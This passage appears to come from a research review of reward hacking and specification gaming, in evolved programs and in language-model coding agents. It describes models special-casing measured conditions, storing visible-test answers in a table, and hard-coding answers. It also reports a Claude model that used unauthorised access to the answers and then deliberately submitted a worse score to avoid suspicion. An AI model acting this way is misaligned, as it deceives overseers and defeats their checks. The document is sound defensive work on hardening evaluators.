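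The definition is strict, since a single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable even if no search would ever visit that pair. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking" and cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a hand-made proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and argues that a better one would count hacking only when the true reward ends up below a threshold.

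### Whether exploits are easier to find than solutions

A common explanation for exploits is that they are simpler than real solutions, so a search finds them first. In the toy task, 1 ÷ (x − x) has fewer operations than the correct formula. There is good evidence that simple behaviours are easier to find in general.

Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf (2022), in *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming*, generated a billion random programs, each with six instructions and three true-or-false inputs. Such a program could compute any of 256 functions. About 109 million of the programs, or 11%, always returned "false". Only 772 computed the hardest of the study's three search targets, so the always-false function was about 140,000 times as common. Functions that needed more instructions were rarer and harder for searches to find. A review, *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*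 (2026), describes a similar result from simulated biological evolution, where populations discovered common traits orders of magnitude faster than rare ones.

A common behaviour becomes a problem when it also scores well, as always returning "false" does in the exercise on string lengths. But Hu and colleagues also found that searches often reached harder functions by way of simple ones, so a search that passes through simple functions isn't necessarily stuck.

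The bias depends on the instructions available. Langdon (2018), in *The Distribution of Reversible Functions is Normal*, explains that most ordinary operations lose information about their inputs, so a long random program almost certainly returns a constant. Reversible operations preserve this information, and as random circuits built from them grow, every function the circuit can compute becomes equally likely.

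Langdon's experiments also show that a search can find extremely rare programs. The task was a six-input multiplexer, a smaller version of the 11-input problem on which crossover did well. As reversible circuits with spare wires grow large, the fraction that solve the task approaches about one in 2⁶⁴, and a sample of more than ten million random circuits with spare wires contained no solution. Yet an evolving population of 500 found a solution in each of ten runs, within 220 generations, because partly correct circuits scored better than random ones and led towards a solution.

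None of these studies compared exploits with real solutions, and some recorded exploits don't fit the explanation. For example, CacheCraft's search found a sound program almost 200 steps before an exploit replaced it. An exploit can win even if it is rare or appears after a real solution. In the model above, only 1 candidate in 1,000 uses the loophole, but such a candidate still wins nearly every time one appears.

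### Gallego's experiment with held-out conditions

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, measured how often a language model's apparent improvements disappeared under a condition that the search had not used. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked on kernels for Apple's graphics processors, in one suite of 10 scientific tasks and another of 12 cryptographic tasks.

Each search kept one program at a time. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model received the current program, its speed and any errors, and proposed a new version, which replaced the old one only if it scored higher. The score was based on speed, typically under three conditions, such as three input sizes, and any wrong answer reduced it to zero. Each task also had one held-out condition, such as a new size or a different kind of data, which Gallego tested only after the search. The prompts contained no instruction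 to game the test.

In 53 of the 65 completed searches, the final program was at least 5% faster than the starting program under the measured conditions. In 16 of those 53 (30%), it did not reach that speedup under the held-out condition or gave wrong answers there. An auditor, the language model Claude Fable 5, examined each failure and graded its cause. The speeds below are multiples of the starting program's speed.

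| Grade | Cause | Failures | Example | Measured | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tuned for the measured conditions and neglected elsewhere | 9 | Sumcheck, Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| B | Wrong answers in code that the search never ran | 2 | Lookup argument, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | wrong |
| D | Method suited only to the measured sizes or data | 3 | Bucket sums, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 |
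| Benign | No room to go faster | 2 | Number-theoretic transform, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40 | 1.01 |

Sumcheck is a step in some cryptographic proofs, and the degree of the calculation, d, is a setting that the program reads when it runs. All the measured conditions used d = 2. In round four, Opus 4.7 added a special case:

```
if d == 2:
    run the fast version
else:
    run the general version
```

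Its explanation called d = 2 "the benchmark case". The search improved only the fast version. The held-out condition used d = 3 and a different number system, so the new program ran its general version and was 10% slower than the program it had replaced.

In another grade A program, which had no special case, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine so that it used more of the processor's fast local storage. Under the measured conditions, each thread ran the routine three times, and the program became 2.10 times as fast. Under the held-out condition, each thread ran it 15 times and used up that storage, and the speed fell to 0.34 times the original. The model's reasoning never mentioned the held-out condition.

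Gallego calls both of these gaming, but they are also overfitting. The sumcheck program really was eight times faster under the conditions that the search measured, unlike a kernel that passes its test by doing nothing. The grades are somewhat uncertain. A second language model graded 21 programs without seeing the first set of grades and agreed on 15, or on 18 when the question was only whether a program was gamed or benign.

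The 30% is uncertain too. Even if the 53 wins were independent, they would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 44%. Gallego also ran each combination of task and model only once, on one type of chip. Repeating three of the Opus searches gave mixed results. A program that had transferred well did so again. The new sumcheck program was again about 10% slower under the held-out condition, but for a different reason. On the task with the shared routine, no new program beat the starting one.

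### The redaction test

Grade C, which is not in the table, covers programs that passed because the task description revealed the held-out condition. The descriptions of three of the cryptographic tasks did this by mistake. Four winning programs included code written specifically for the held-out condition, and they count among the 37 successes.

To test whether the leak caused this, Gallego reran the three tasks with all three models, once with the original description and once with the held-out condition removed from it. With the original description, four of the nine winners had special code for the held-out condition. After the condition was removed, the winners for those four pairs of task and model no longer had such code. One other winner, from GPT-5.5, covered the held-out condition anyway, probably because it is a standard size in published cryptography.

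The leak had little effect on how many programs passed. Seven of nine passed when the description revealed the held-out condition, and eight of nine passed when it didn't. Gallego points to the Kyber transform task, where GPT-5.5's held-out speed fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 without the leak. But Opus went from wrong answers to 2.29 on that task, and Gemini rose from 0.54 to 2.17. Each combination was run only once, so the speeds alone don't show whether the leak or chance caused these changes. The code is better evidence, because GPT-5.5 wrote a special case for the held-out condition only with the leak.

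### A limit on how far a score can drift

Gallego also proves a limit on inflation that holds for any search method and depends on how much information the search has received from its tests. Suppose the evaluator scores candidates on N cases drawn at random from the task, and the search receives k bits of feedback in total. Reporting which of two programs scored higher provides one bit.

With k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of feedback, so the search can only ever reach a limited number of candidates, at most 2ᵏ⁺¹. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that any one of them scores more than r above its true average. That chance is at most e^(−2Nr² ÷ B²), where B is the range of possible scores. Multiplying it by the number of candidates gives a limit on the chance that any of them is overrated by more than r. Setting the result equal to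 β and solving for r gives

r = B × √(((k + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1 ÷ β)) ÷ 2N)

With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate is overrated by more than r. For long searches, r grows roughly with the square root of k ÷ N.

For ten comparisons and 95% confidence, the bracket is about 10.6, so a margin of 0.1 of the score range needs about 530 cases. With only three cases, as in a typical task in the experiment, the margin is 1.33 times the whole range, so it guarantees nothing. The models also saw exact speeds, which Gallego counts as 1,920 bits over ten rounds. With that many bits, a margin of 0.1 would need about 67,000 cases.

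Gallego also shows that inflation can grow at this rate if programs can detect which kind of case they are running on. Suppose there are 12 equally common kinds, arranged in six pairs. For each pair, the search compares a neutral program with one that does better on the first kind and equally worse on the second. The result shows which kind happens to be more common among the test cases. The final program does well on the more common kind in each pair and badly on the other, so its true average is the same as the neutral program's, but its score is higher. With 48 test cases and six comparisons, the proof guarantees an average inflation of at least 3 points out of 100, and a simulation gave 14.

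For most searches, the limit is far too cautious to use as a forecast, because crossover isn't designed to produce comparisons that extract information about the test cases. A classic run with 50 generations, 1,000 programs and tournaments of two makes about 95,000 comparisons, so the formula would require more than three million cases. Helmuth and Spector recommend 100 to 200, and many programs evolved on that many cases also pass a much larger test set.

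The limit also doesn't account for loopholes in the evaluator. It applies to the gap between a program's score on the N cases and the average score the same evaluator would give over all possible cases. Testing CacheCraft's exploit on more cases would therefore only have confirmed the wrong score.

### How other studies define a hack

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports much higher rates. The agents improved programs for 100 steps using a public score, and the researchers checked the results with a private one. For 43 kernel tasks, the public score was the kernel's own speed, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. A result counted as a hack if the kernel became faster but training didn't, or if the private test failed. By this definition, 73.8% were hacks. On ten algorithm-design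 tasks, where the private score used more test cases, the rate was 46.8%.

Honest work can also fit this definition. If a kernel accounts for 1% of training time, doubling its speed makes training about 0.5% faster, which a noisy measurement could easily miss. Such a result would count as benign in Gallego's audit.

The trend over time is more informative because the definition stays the same. On the kernel tasks, the gap between the public and private success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. This resembles the loophole model, in which more search produces more false winners, but the early steps may also use up the real improvements.

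The researchers also had the agent review its own work for signs of hacking. On the kernel tasks, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 61.5% when the agent did this after a random 15% of steps, but did not improve at 10% or 20%. The drop may be chance, since there is no obvious reason for only the middle setting to work. When the agent reviewed its work after each new best score, the rate fell to 59.1% on the kernel tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the algorithm tasks.

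The same team's *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between two test scores instead of counting hacks. Agents build 30 complete programs, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. They can run visible tests that each check one feature, and the researchers then run held-out tests that combine features. The "reward hacking gap" is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed. For the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though individual results varied widely.

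One agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. It first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

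Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because its grouping code couldn't use columns from a joined table. This is a real defect, but it can arise without any gaming. If each feature works 95% of the time and failures are independent, a test of one feature passes 95% of the time and a test of three passes about 86%, a gap of nine points.

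Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, without using SpecBench. It had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. The tests used to develop it had contained only valid programs, so this is reward hacking only in a very loose sense.

The same data can give different rates depending on the definition. Gallego's 30% counts every win that failed to transfer. If we count only the wins that were no faster than the original or gave wrong answers, as the workshop paper does, the rate falls to 13 of 53, or 25%. If we count only grades A and B, it falls to 11 of 53, or 21%.

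More optimisation doesn't always produce more hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) adapted the workshop paper's kernel test and ran it on a series of agents, each an improved version of an earlier one. The hacking rate fell along the series, even though kernel tasks weren't used to choose the agents. The paper could not identify which changes caused the fall.

*EvilGenie* (2025) looks for cheating more directly, by checking whether agents on programming problems hard-code the answers or edit the test files. A language model that judged the solutions was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and held-out tests added very little. The same probably wouldn't be true for Gallego's kernels, because the program that fell to 0.34 of its original speed contained no suspicious special case, such as a table of stored answers, that a reader could recognise.

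## Hardening the evaluator and testing the winner

No single check catches every failure described so far, so designers need several, and some of the cheapest come before the search starts.

### Before the run

The evaluator should check that an output is valid before scoring it. Poudel and colleagues added such a check after CacheCraft's programs got high scores by keeping every token. A program that picks individual tokens must now return exactly the budgeted number of positions, with no repeats and none outside the text. If it doesn't, the evaluator marks the output as invalid rather than treating it as a poor result.

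A penalty would be weaker. CacheCraft's first exploit would still have beaten its corrected version after losing 20 points.

Validity checks take almost no computing time, but they miss whatever the designer didn't think to require. Some CacheCraft programs keep blocks of 20 tokens, so they can't meet a budget of 491 exactly. The positions they keep must be unique and inside the text, there must be at least one, and every text in a batch must keep the same number. A program that kept everything would meet those conditions, so the evaluator also needs an upper limit, such as 500, the budget rounded up to whole blocks.

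Strict rules can also stall a search. One mathematician using AlphaEvolve wanted to slice every edge in a construction with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible. Bäuerle and colleagues quote a discussion in which the AlphaEvolve team blamed the lack of progress on a score that gave no credit for getting closer. The team suggested allowing missed edges but penalizing them heavily, although the mathematician warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing them all. A sensible compromise is to reject malformed outputs, give partial credit on the mathematical conditions, and separately record the best candidate that meets all of them.

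The next step is to keep tests and answers where a candidate can't read or change them. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a kernel benchmark, runs candidates in separate processes and copies the inputs afresh between timed runs. Without the fresh copies, a kernel could compute the answer once, store it and return it in later runs. The benchmark also checks for work that a kernel has moved to a queue the timer doesn't measure.

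Two of the earlier exploits have simple remedies of this kind. The evaluator can fill the output memory with an impossible value before each test, so that a kernel that does nothing returns that value instead of the reference's answer. It can also require candidates to send their answers as plain text and build its own list from that text, so that AlphaEvolve's redefined list can no longer report a false length.

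Isolation slows every evaluation a little, and it fails if the designer overlooks a route to the answers. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes coding tasks that still contained the project's version history, and the company's agent found the reference solution there. Removing the history exposed further layers of exploits, and Poolside concluded that patching benchmarks could not fix the deepest layer. The US standards agency NIST found a different route on SWE-bench Verified. Its agents had internet access to install software, which also let them look up newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix.

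The system must also enforce any limit on which code the search may edit, since CacheCraft's lock was only a comment. It can paste only the editable lines from each candidate into a clean copy of the file. This adds almost no overhead, but in Python the editable lines can still replace a locked function while the program runs. Any code the score depends on should therefore run in the evaluator's own process.

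Finally, the designer can look for loopholes before running the search. AlphaEvolve's users first ran their starting program and evaluator in a sandbox, where they could inspect the resulting scores and pictures. Then a critique agent, a language model prompted with a list of exploits the AlphaEvolve team had already encountered, examined the set-up. This trial took little time and computation compared with a full search, which can take thousands of model calls over several days.

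Bäuerle and colleagues say the critique agent was good at spotting common exploits, but acknowledge having little evidence on how well such tools work. Exploits were still common afterwards, and one user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Checking for known exploits can also miss new ones. Zhong and colleagues go further in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), where one model attacks a benchmark's tests and another repairs them. After each repair, someone should check that a known good solution still passes, because a stricter test may also reject honest work.

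### During the run

A sudden jump in the score is a reason to pause the search and read the program responsible. Poolside became suspicious when its agent's score rose sharply on one benchmark and not on others. But a jump can also come from a real discovery, and an exploit that improves gradually won't cause a jump.

Some scores are impossible, and a short calculation can show where the limit lies. A common test for evolutionary systems is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The circles can't cover more than the whole square, so π × Σr² is at most 1. For a given total of squares, the sum of the radii is largest when they are all equal, which gives

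Σr ≤ √(26 ÷ π) ≈ 2.88

so any higher score must come from an exploit or a bug.

Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends a similar check for kernels. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second in the number format used, so the calculation takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the numbers to and from memory takes at least 0.03 milliseconds. A kernel timed at less than 0.14 milliseconds can't have done the full calculation, but one that skips half the work and takes 0.2 milliseconds would pass this check.

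Changing the inputs during the run makes it harder for a program to store answers. The lab's updated KernelBench can draw inputs from several distributions, including ones with many extreme values and ones with only positive values. Competing programs should get the same new inputs, or one could win because its batch was easier.

Testing on new inputs doesn't help if the right answer hardly depends on them. METR's quality filters removed 43 KernelBench tasks, some because their outputs couldn't be distinguished from noise of about 0.01. A program that always returns zeros can pass a task like that.

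*KernelGenBench* (2026) checks whether the submitted kernel does anything. It runs the program normally, then replaces the kernel with one that does nothing and runs it again. If the output is the same, the kernel wasn't needed. This check and others caught 13 submissions when models had one attempt per task and 30 when they had five. The replacement test requires one extra run, and a kernel that does only a trivial part of the work would pass it.

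### Keeping exploits out of the next generation

Once the evaluator detects an exploit, the system should not breed from the program that uses it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* reports that after an agent games the test once, its later attempts tend to inherit the exploit.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes an evolutionary system called Vesper. After Vesper scores a program, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs flagged as exploits can't become parents.

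Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on the 26-circle problem, where AlphaEvolve had reached 2.6358. They gave every setup 40 million tokens and two runs. The table shows the runs in which agents could not consult a database of earlier attempts. The inspector was always gpt-5.1-codex-mini, the cheaper of the two OpenAI models that wrote the programs.

| Model writing the programs | Inspection | Average number of programs | Flagged | Highest score recorded | Highest score up to 3 |
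|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 452 | – | over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

The paper concludes that inspection helped gpt-5.2-codex. Inspection kept absurd scores out of the results, but discarding every score above 3 at the end of the run gave the same best packing to five decimal places. Inspection also used tokens that could have gone toward more programs. With the database on, the inspected runs did slightly worse, reaching 2.63110 against 2.63599 without inspection. Two runs per set-up are too few to show whether any of these small differences are real.

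Inspection might be more useful on a task with no known limit, where nobody could discard exploits by score alone, but Vesper's experiment doesn't test that. Ishibashi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but their evidence comes from two models and one task.

Vesper gives each agent its own working copy of the project, which stops agents from overwriting one another's files. The separate copies don't keep the tests out of the agents' reach, because each copy starts from a version that contains the evaluation code.

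Inspectors make mistakes too. Suppose 10 of 1,000 programs are exploits, and the inspector catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the legitimate programs. About 50 of the 60 programs it flags will be legitimate. The blog post *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* reports false alarms in a kernel challenge run by METR, although it describes only one person's experience. Once flagged programs can't reproduce, the inspector is part of the evaluator, so the search favours exploits the inspector misses. A person should check samples of both the flagged and the accepted programs.

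### KernelGuard

The largest set of figures on detection comes from live competitions. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe a system that screened entries to three contests for fast kernels on AMD chips in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*. Both people and coding agents took part, and the evaluation code was public. KernelGuard combines fixed rules written by experts, checks against the hardware's limits, and a language model that looks for exploits. When the model flags an exploit with high confidence, the system turns the finding into a new fixed rule, so catching the same trick again takes little computation.

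Before KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacked. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were. The whole period lasted 32 days.

Blocking known exploits probably accounts for some of the ninefold drop, but contestants may also have left, or moved on from looking for loopholes to refining a kernel that worked. A few agents can also dominate the count. If a single agent had sent 200 hacked kernels a day for 20 days and then stopped, it would account for 4,000 of the first 4,889, and the earlier rate without that agent would be only 0.65%.

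The second figure also depends on how many exploits went unnoticed. If 1% of the submissions counted as honest were exploits, the later rate would be 1.4% instead of 0.37%. A stronger test would apply KernelGuard to a random half of the contestants over the same weeks and have people audit a sample from each half.

### Tests that improve along with the programs

The checks so far mostly stay fixed while the programs change. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved the tests as well. His programs were sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons. Each comparison swaps the values at two positions in a list if they are in the wrong order.

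Hillis wanted short networks that could sort any 16 numbers. Evolution soon produced networks that sorted most of the ordinary test lists, so most of the tests no longer separated good networks from bad ones. He therefore evolved a second population, made up of test cases. As *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) explains, a network's score rose with the number of test cases it sorted, and a test case's score rose with the number of times it made a network fail.

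A network for four numbers shows why this helps. Suppose it compares positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 4. It sorts 12 of the 16 possible lists of zeros and ones, and fails on 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010. It would pass about 75% of tests drawn at random from these lists, but evolving tests would concentrate on the four it fails. Adding a comparison between positions 2 and 3 makes the network correct. Hillis's best network for 16 numbers needed only one more comparison than the best known.

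The tests can become too hard. If every program fails every test, they all get the same score and selection has no basis for choosing between them. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) calls this disengagement and proposes one remedy. An earlier remedy, from *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), makes the tests less harsh by letting a test that most programs fail score higher than one that they all fail. The paper's results suggest that this can help with sorting networks.

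Evolved tests need their own validity rules because they, too, can exploit the evaluator. If a test list could contain a missing value that no network can compare, every network would fail the test, and the test would get a perfect score.

Even a population of hard tests can miss a failure. Sorting networks are an exception because they can be tested completely. A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort every list of numbers, so if a 16-number network sorts all 65,536 such lists, it is correct. Most programs have no such shortcut, but for some, software called a formal verifier can either prove that the program meets a written specification on every input or find an input on which it fails.

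Putting a verifier in the loop gives counterexample-driven genetic programming:

```
tests = a few inputs
repeat:
    program = evolve until a program passes all the tests
    failure = verifier(program, specification)
    if there is no failure:
        return program
    add failure to tests
```

*CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes the general loop, in which any method can propose the programs. *Using Program Synthesis for Program Analysis* (2015) uses genetic programming as one of its methods and scores each program by how many of the collected inputs it handles correctly.

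*Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking* (Katz and Peled, 2014) adds a second kind of partial credit. For each requirement, the verifier reports whether a program is wrong on every input, right on some, or right on all. The paper uses this method to evolve a program that averages two whole numbers and rounds down, which is difficult because adding the numbers first can give a total too large to store. The last column shows the error the verifier found, illustrated with this report's own examples using 8-bit numbers (0 to 255).

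| Program | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | Add the numbers, then halve the total | Large inputs: 200 + 100 is stored as 44, so the answer is 22 instead of 150 |
| B | Halve each number, then add | Two odd inputs: 3 and 5 give 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 4 |
| C | (X and Y) + half of (X xor Y) | Nowhere |

Program C works on the numbers' binary digits. "X and Y" keeps the digits that are 1 in both numbers, and "X xor Y" keeps those that are 1 in only one of them. A digit that is 1 in both numbers adds its full value to the average, and a digit that is 1 in only one adds half its value. For 200 and 100, this gives 64 + 172/2 = 150.

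Random testing would have caught A and B quickly. The verifier is more valuable when failures are rare. A program that is wrong on one input in four billion would almost certainly pass 2,000 random tests, but a verifier could still find that input.

Verification can take much longer than running tests, so Katz and Peled's system also scores new programs on the failing inputs it has collected. The method also needs a specification precise enough for a computer to check, and in this work it handled only programs without loops. No general method can exist for verifying systems with an arbitrary number of interacting processes. For these systems, Katz and Peled evolved set-ups designed to make a program fail and accepted a program that passed enough of them, which is evidence that the program is correct but does not prove it. Evolving set-ups this way exposed an error in a published communication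 protocol, and the search then found a correction.

### What a proof settles

A machine-checked proof shows that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers, but the specification may not capture what the designer wanted. If the specification for a sorting program required only that the output be in order, a verifier would correctly prove that a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

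Program C has a less obvious gap. It is proven correct for every pair of 8-bit numbers from 0 to 255, but many programs use the same eight bits to store −128 to 127, with −1 stored as the pattern for 255. If such a program uses C to average −1 and 1, C returns the pattern for −128 instead of 0.

A proof's assumptions need reading too. Gallego used the proof checker Lean to verify the 46 theorems behind the limits on score inflation, and assumed two known inequalities without proving them in Lean. Both are standard results, so there is little risk here, but a false assumption could make a checked proof worthless.

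### After the run

Held-out tests are useful only if the search could not have tailored programs to them. Gallego's first rule is to check that the task description doesn't reveal the held-out condition. The second is to assume that a model can predict any condition from a short public list, such as the standard sizes used in cryptography. Better choices include an unusual distribution of data or a size that doesn't fit the usual pattern. In two of Gallego's tasks, GPT-5.5 wrote special code for sizes such as 256 and 1,024, which are powers of two. The held-out sizes, 192 and 1,536, exposed this because they are not powers of two.

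The third rule is not to rely on written prohibitions. In the sumcheck task description, models were instructed not to hard-code particular settings. The winning program's special case complied with that instruction because the program read the setting at run time.

True-or-false tasks need extra care because a wrong program can often give the right answer by chance. Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf (2021), in *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms*, report that programs evolved for these tasks often pass the training cases and then do badly on new ones, particularly with lexicase selection.

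The final test should measure performance as well as correctness. Gallego graded nine programs as tuned for the measured conditions and neglected elsewhere. Eight of them gave correct answers under the held-out condition but ran slower than the program they had replaced, so a test of correctness alone would have passed all eight.

A designer should also use each held-out set only once. If the designer changes the program after a failure and tests it on the same set, that set becomes part of the search. New test data can take a lot of work to produce, so it makes sense to run the checks that take less work first.

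One check is to read the code. Gallego recommends a simple text search for places where a program tests the value of a setting. A match doesn't prove gaming. One of Opus 4.7's programs had separate code for each of three settings, but it tuned all three equally well and passed the held-out test. The search also misses some of the worst failures. One program gave wrong answers because a constant was off by 5 in about 8.6 billion, an error few readers would notice.

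Reading a program's code can reveal exploits that tests miss. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) added hidden tests and a fairer speed comparison to KernelBench, then had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read the submitted kernels. The audit led to six confirmed exploits that neither change had stopped.

Running the winner again takes little effort and can show whether its result depends on chance or on one machine. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that appeared to be 104 times as fast as PyTorch while reading meaningless data. It passed the company's checks until they included one for determinism, which requires that the same input always give the same output. Running the winner on a second machine can reveal whether it depends on quirks of the first, as Thompson's evolved circuit did. Neither repeat helps if the evaluator itself is wrong, so an important result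 should also be tested with a second evaluator written by someone else.

Gallego's last rule is to report both how many programs failed and why, because a program with no room to go faster is a different problem from one with special code for the test.

### A checklist applied to one winner

Suppose a company evolves a program that packs parcels into crates, each holding up to 100 kilograms. The search scores programs on 200 orders of 120 parcels each. The starting program uses 52.0 crates per order on average and the winner uses 48.0, a saving of 7.7%.

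| Check | Result | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Is every output valid? | All 200 orders have each parcel exactly once and no crate over 100 kg | Continue |
| Is the score possible? | The parcels' total weight requires at least 47.1 crates on average | Continue, but 48.0 is close |
| Did the score jump? | One edit cut the average from 50.6 to 48.0 | Read that edit |
| Does the code look general? | The edit uses a new packing method only if an order has exactly 120 parcels | Test other sizes |
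| Does it work on new orders of the same kind? | On 2,000 new orders of 120 parcels, 48.2 crates against 52.1 | Rule out overfitting to the 200 orders |
| Does it work under conditions the search couldn't guess? | On 2,000 orders of 87 to 143 parcels, with more heavy ones, 54.9 crates against 54.1 | Reject the winner as it stands |
| Does it run elsewhere? | 2.6 seconds per order on the warehouse's computer, which allows 5 | No change needed |

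The winner is 1.5% worse than the starting program on the varied orders, but its new method may still be good. The company removes the condition about 120 parcels, so that the method runs on every order, and tests the program on another 2,000 unused varied orders. The revised program needs 51.1 crates, compared with 54.3 for the starting program. The company can use this version and should expect to save about 6%, not 7.7%, if its real orders resemble the varied ones.

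## What evolved exploits show about proxy objectives in AI

AI safety researchers often cite evolved exploits in a broader argument about optimising a score. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI lab DeepMind, makes an influential version of this argument, drawing on about 60 examples. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, which includes the exploits described so far. In one example, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead, much as Krcah's "jumpers" turned upside down to raise a foot.

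The argument has three premises:

1. The score and the goal disagree somewhere.
2. The search can reach behaviour that scores well because of the disagreement.
3. A better optimiser can reach more of this behaviour, including solutions too intricate for the designer to foresee.

Krakovna and colleagues conclude that specifying the task correctly can matter more as optimisers improve. They don't blame the optimiser, since for someone comparing learning algorithms on Atari games, a network that finds a scoring bug has done well. The flipped block and Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that surprised the experts and helped win the game, are both unexpected ways to satisfy an objective, but only the objective in Go matched what the designers wanted.

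### How well the premises hold

Scores and goals disagree in most practical tasks. Even a score for stacking two blocks needs several conditions, such as which way up the red block is and whether it lines up with the blue one, and a designer can easily forget one. People can judge outcomes instead, but a simulated hand trained on human judgements learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to grasp the object. Sorting is one exception. A check that the output is in the right order and has the same count of each value as the input covers the whole goal, provided candidate programs can't interfere with the code that runs it.

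The essay also warns that a system acting in the real world might alter its stored objective. Its examples are hypothetical, but a program evolved by GenProg had already done a crude version of this by deleting the target files.

We should expect exploits to win more often when the score has no best possible value, unless the evaluator rejects impossible scores. In the toy task, no formula can beat an error of zero, so an exploit can only tie with x² + x + 1, and a search that finds the correct formula first stops there. The kernel evaluator sets no such limit on speed, so a kernel with a fake 100-fold speedup outscores every legitimate one, no matter when the search finds it.

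The classic cases show that even a weak, blind search finds gaps that its designers missed. They provide little evidence about stronger optimisers, because hardly any of them included a comparison between a weak search and a strong one on the same task. Under the loophole model, a longer search should produce more false winners. A more capable language model differs from a longer search because it is also better at doing the task, so although it may be better at finding loopholes, it depends on them less to score well.

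### How a trained model differs from an evolved program

In genetic programming, the search optimises the score, and the program it returns usually doesn't optimise anything. The program that passed the sorting check by returning an empty list had no model of the check and no intention to pass it. Reinforcement learning also optimises a language model, by making rewarded behaviour more likely. But the finished model can make plans, so on a new task it may try to do what the user wants or try to get a high score.

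Some of the differences make the concern weaker, because a language model has abilities that an expression tree lacks. It has learned from human text that a sorted list should contain the original items, even if no test checks for them. It can follow an instruction not to cheat, and it can report that a test is wrong. Its written reasoning also sometimes reveals an exploit.

Other differences make it stronger. Anyone who knows the language can read a short evolved program, but nobody can read a large model's billions of numbers that way. A model can also apply what it learned on one task to many others, whereas the empty-list program can only return an empty list.

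A language model can also recognise an unfamiliar test the first time it sees one, whereas Ofria's organisms evolved to behave differently in a test only after the same test had screened many generations. The model can then hide the most common warning sign, a suspiciously good score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic documented a case in which its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Ordinary selection for a high score would not favour an evolved program that did this.

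### Cheating on visible tests

Two benchmarks measure how often language models cheat when they can see the tests. *EvilGenie* uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. Each agent gets ten minutes in a folder where it can edit the problem, a blank solution, the test cases and the script that runs them. *EvilGenie* holds back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent.

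Nine of the problems are ambiguous, because the tests reject some correct answers or contradict the problem's description. For one input in one of these problems, any pair (A, 1) is correct if A is a positive whole number up to 10¹⁸, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). An agent is very unlikely to pass unless it copies that answer into its code.

| Agent | Hard-coded answers, 145 clear problems | Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems |
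|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 2 |

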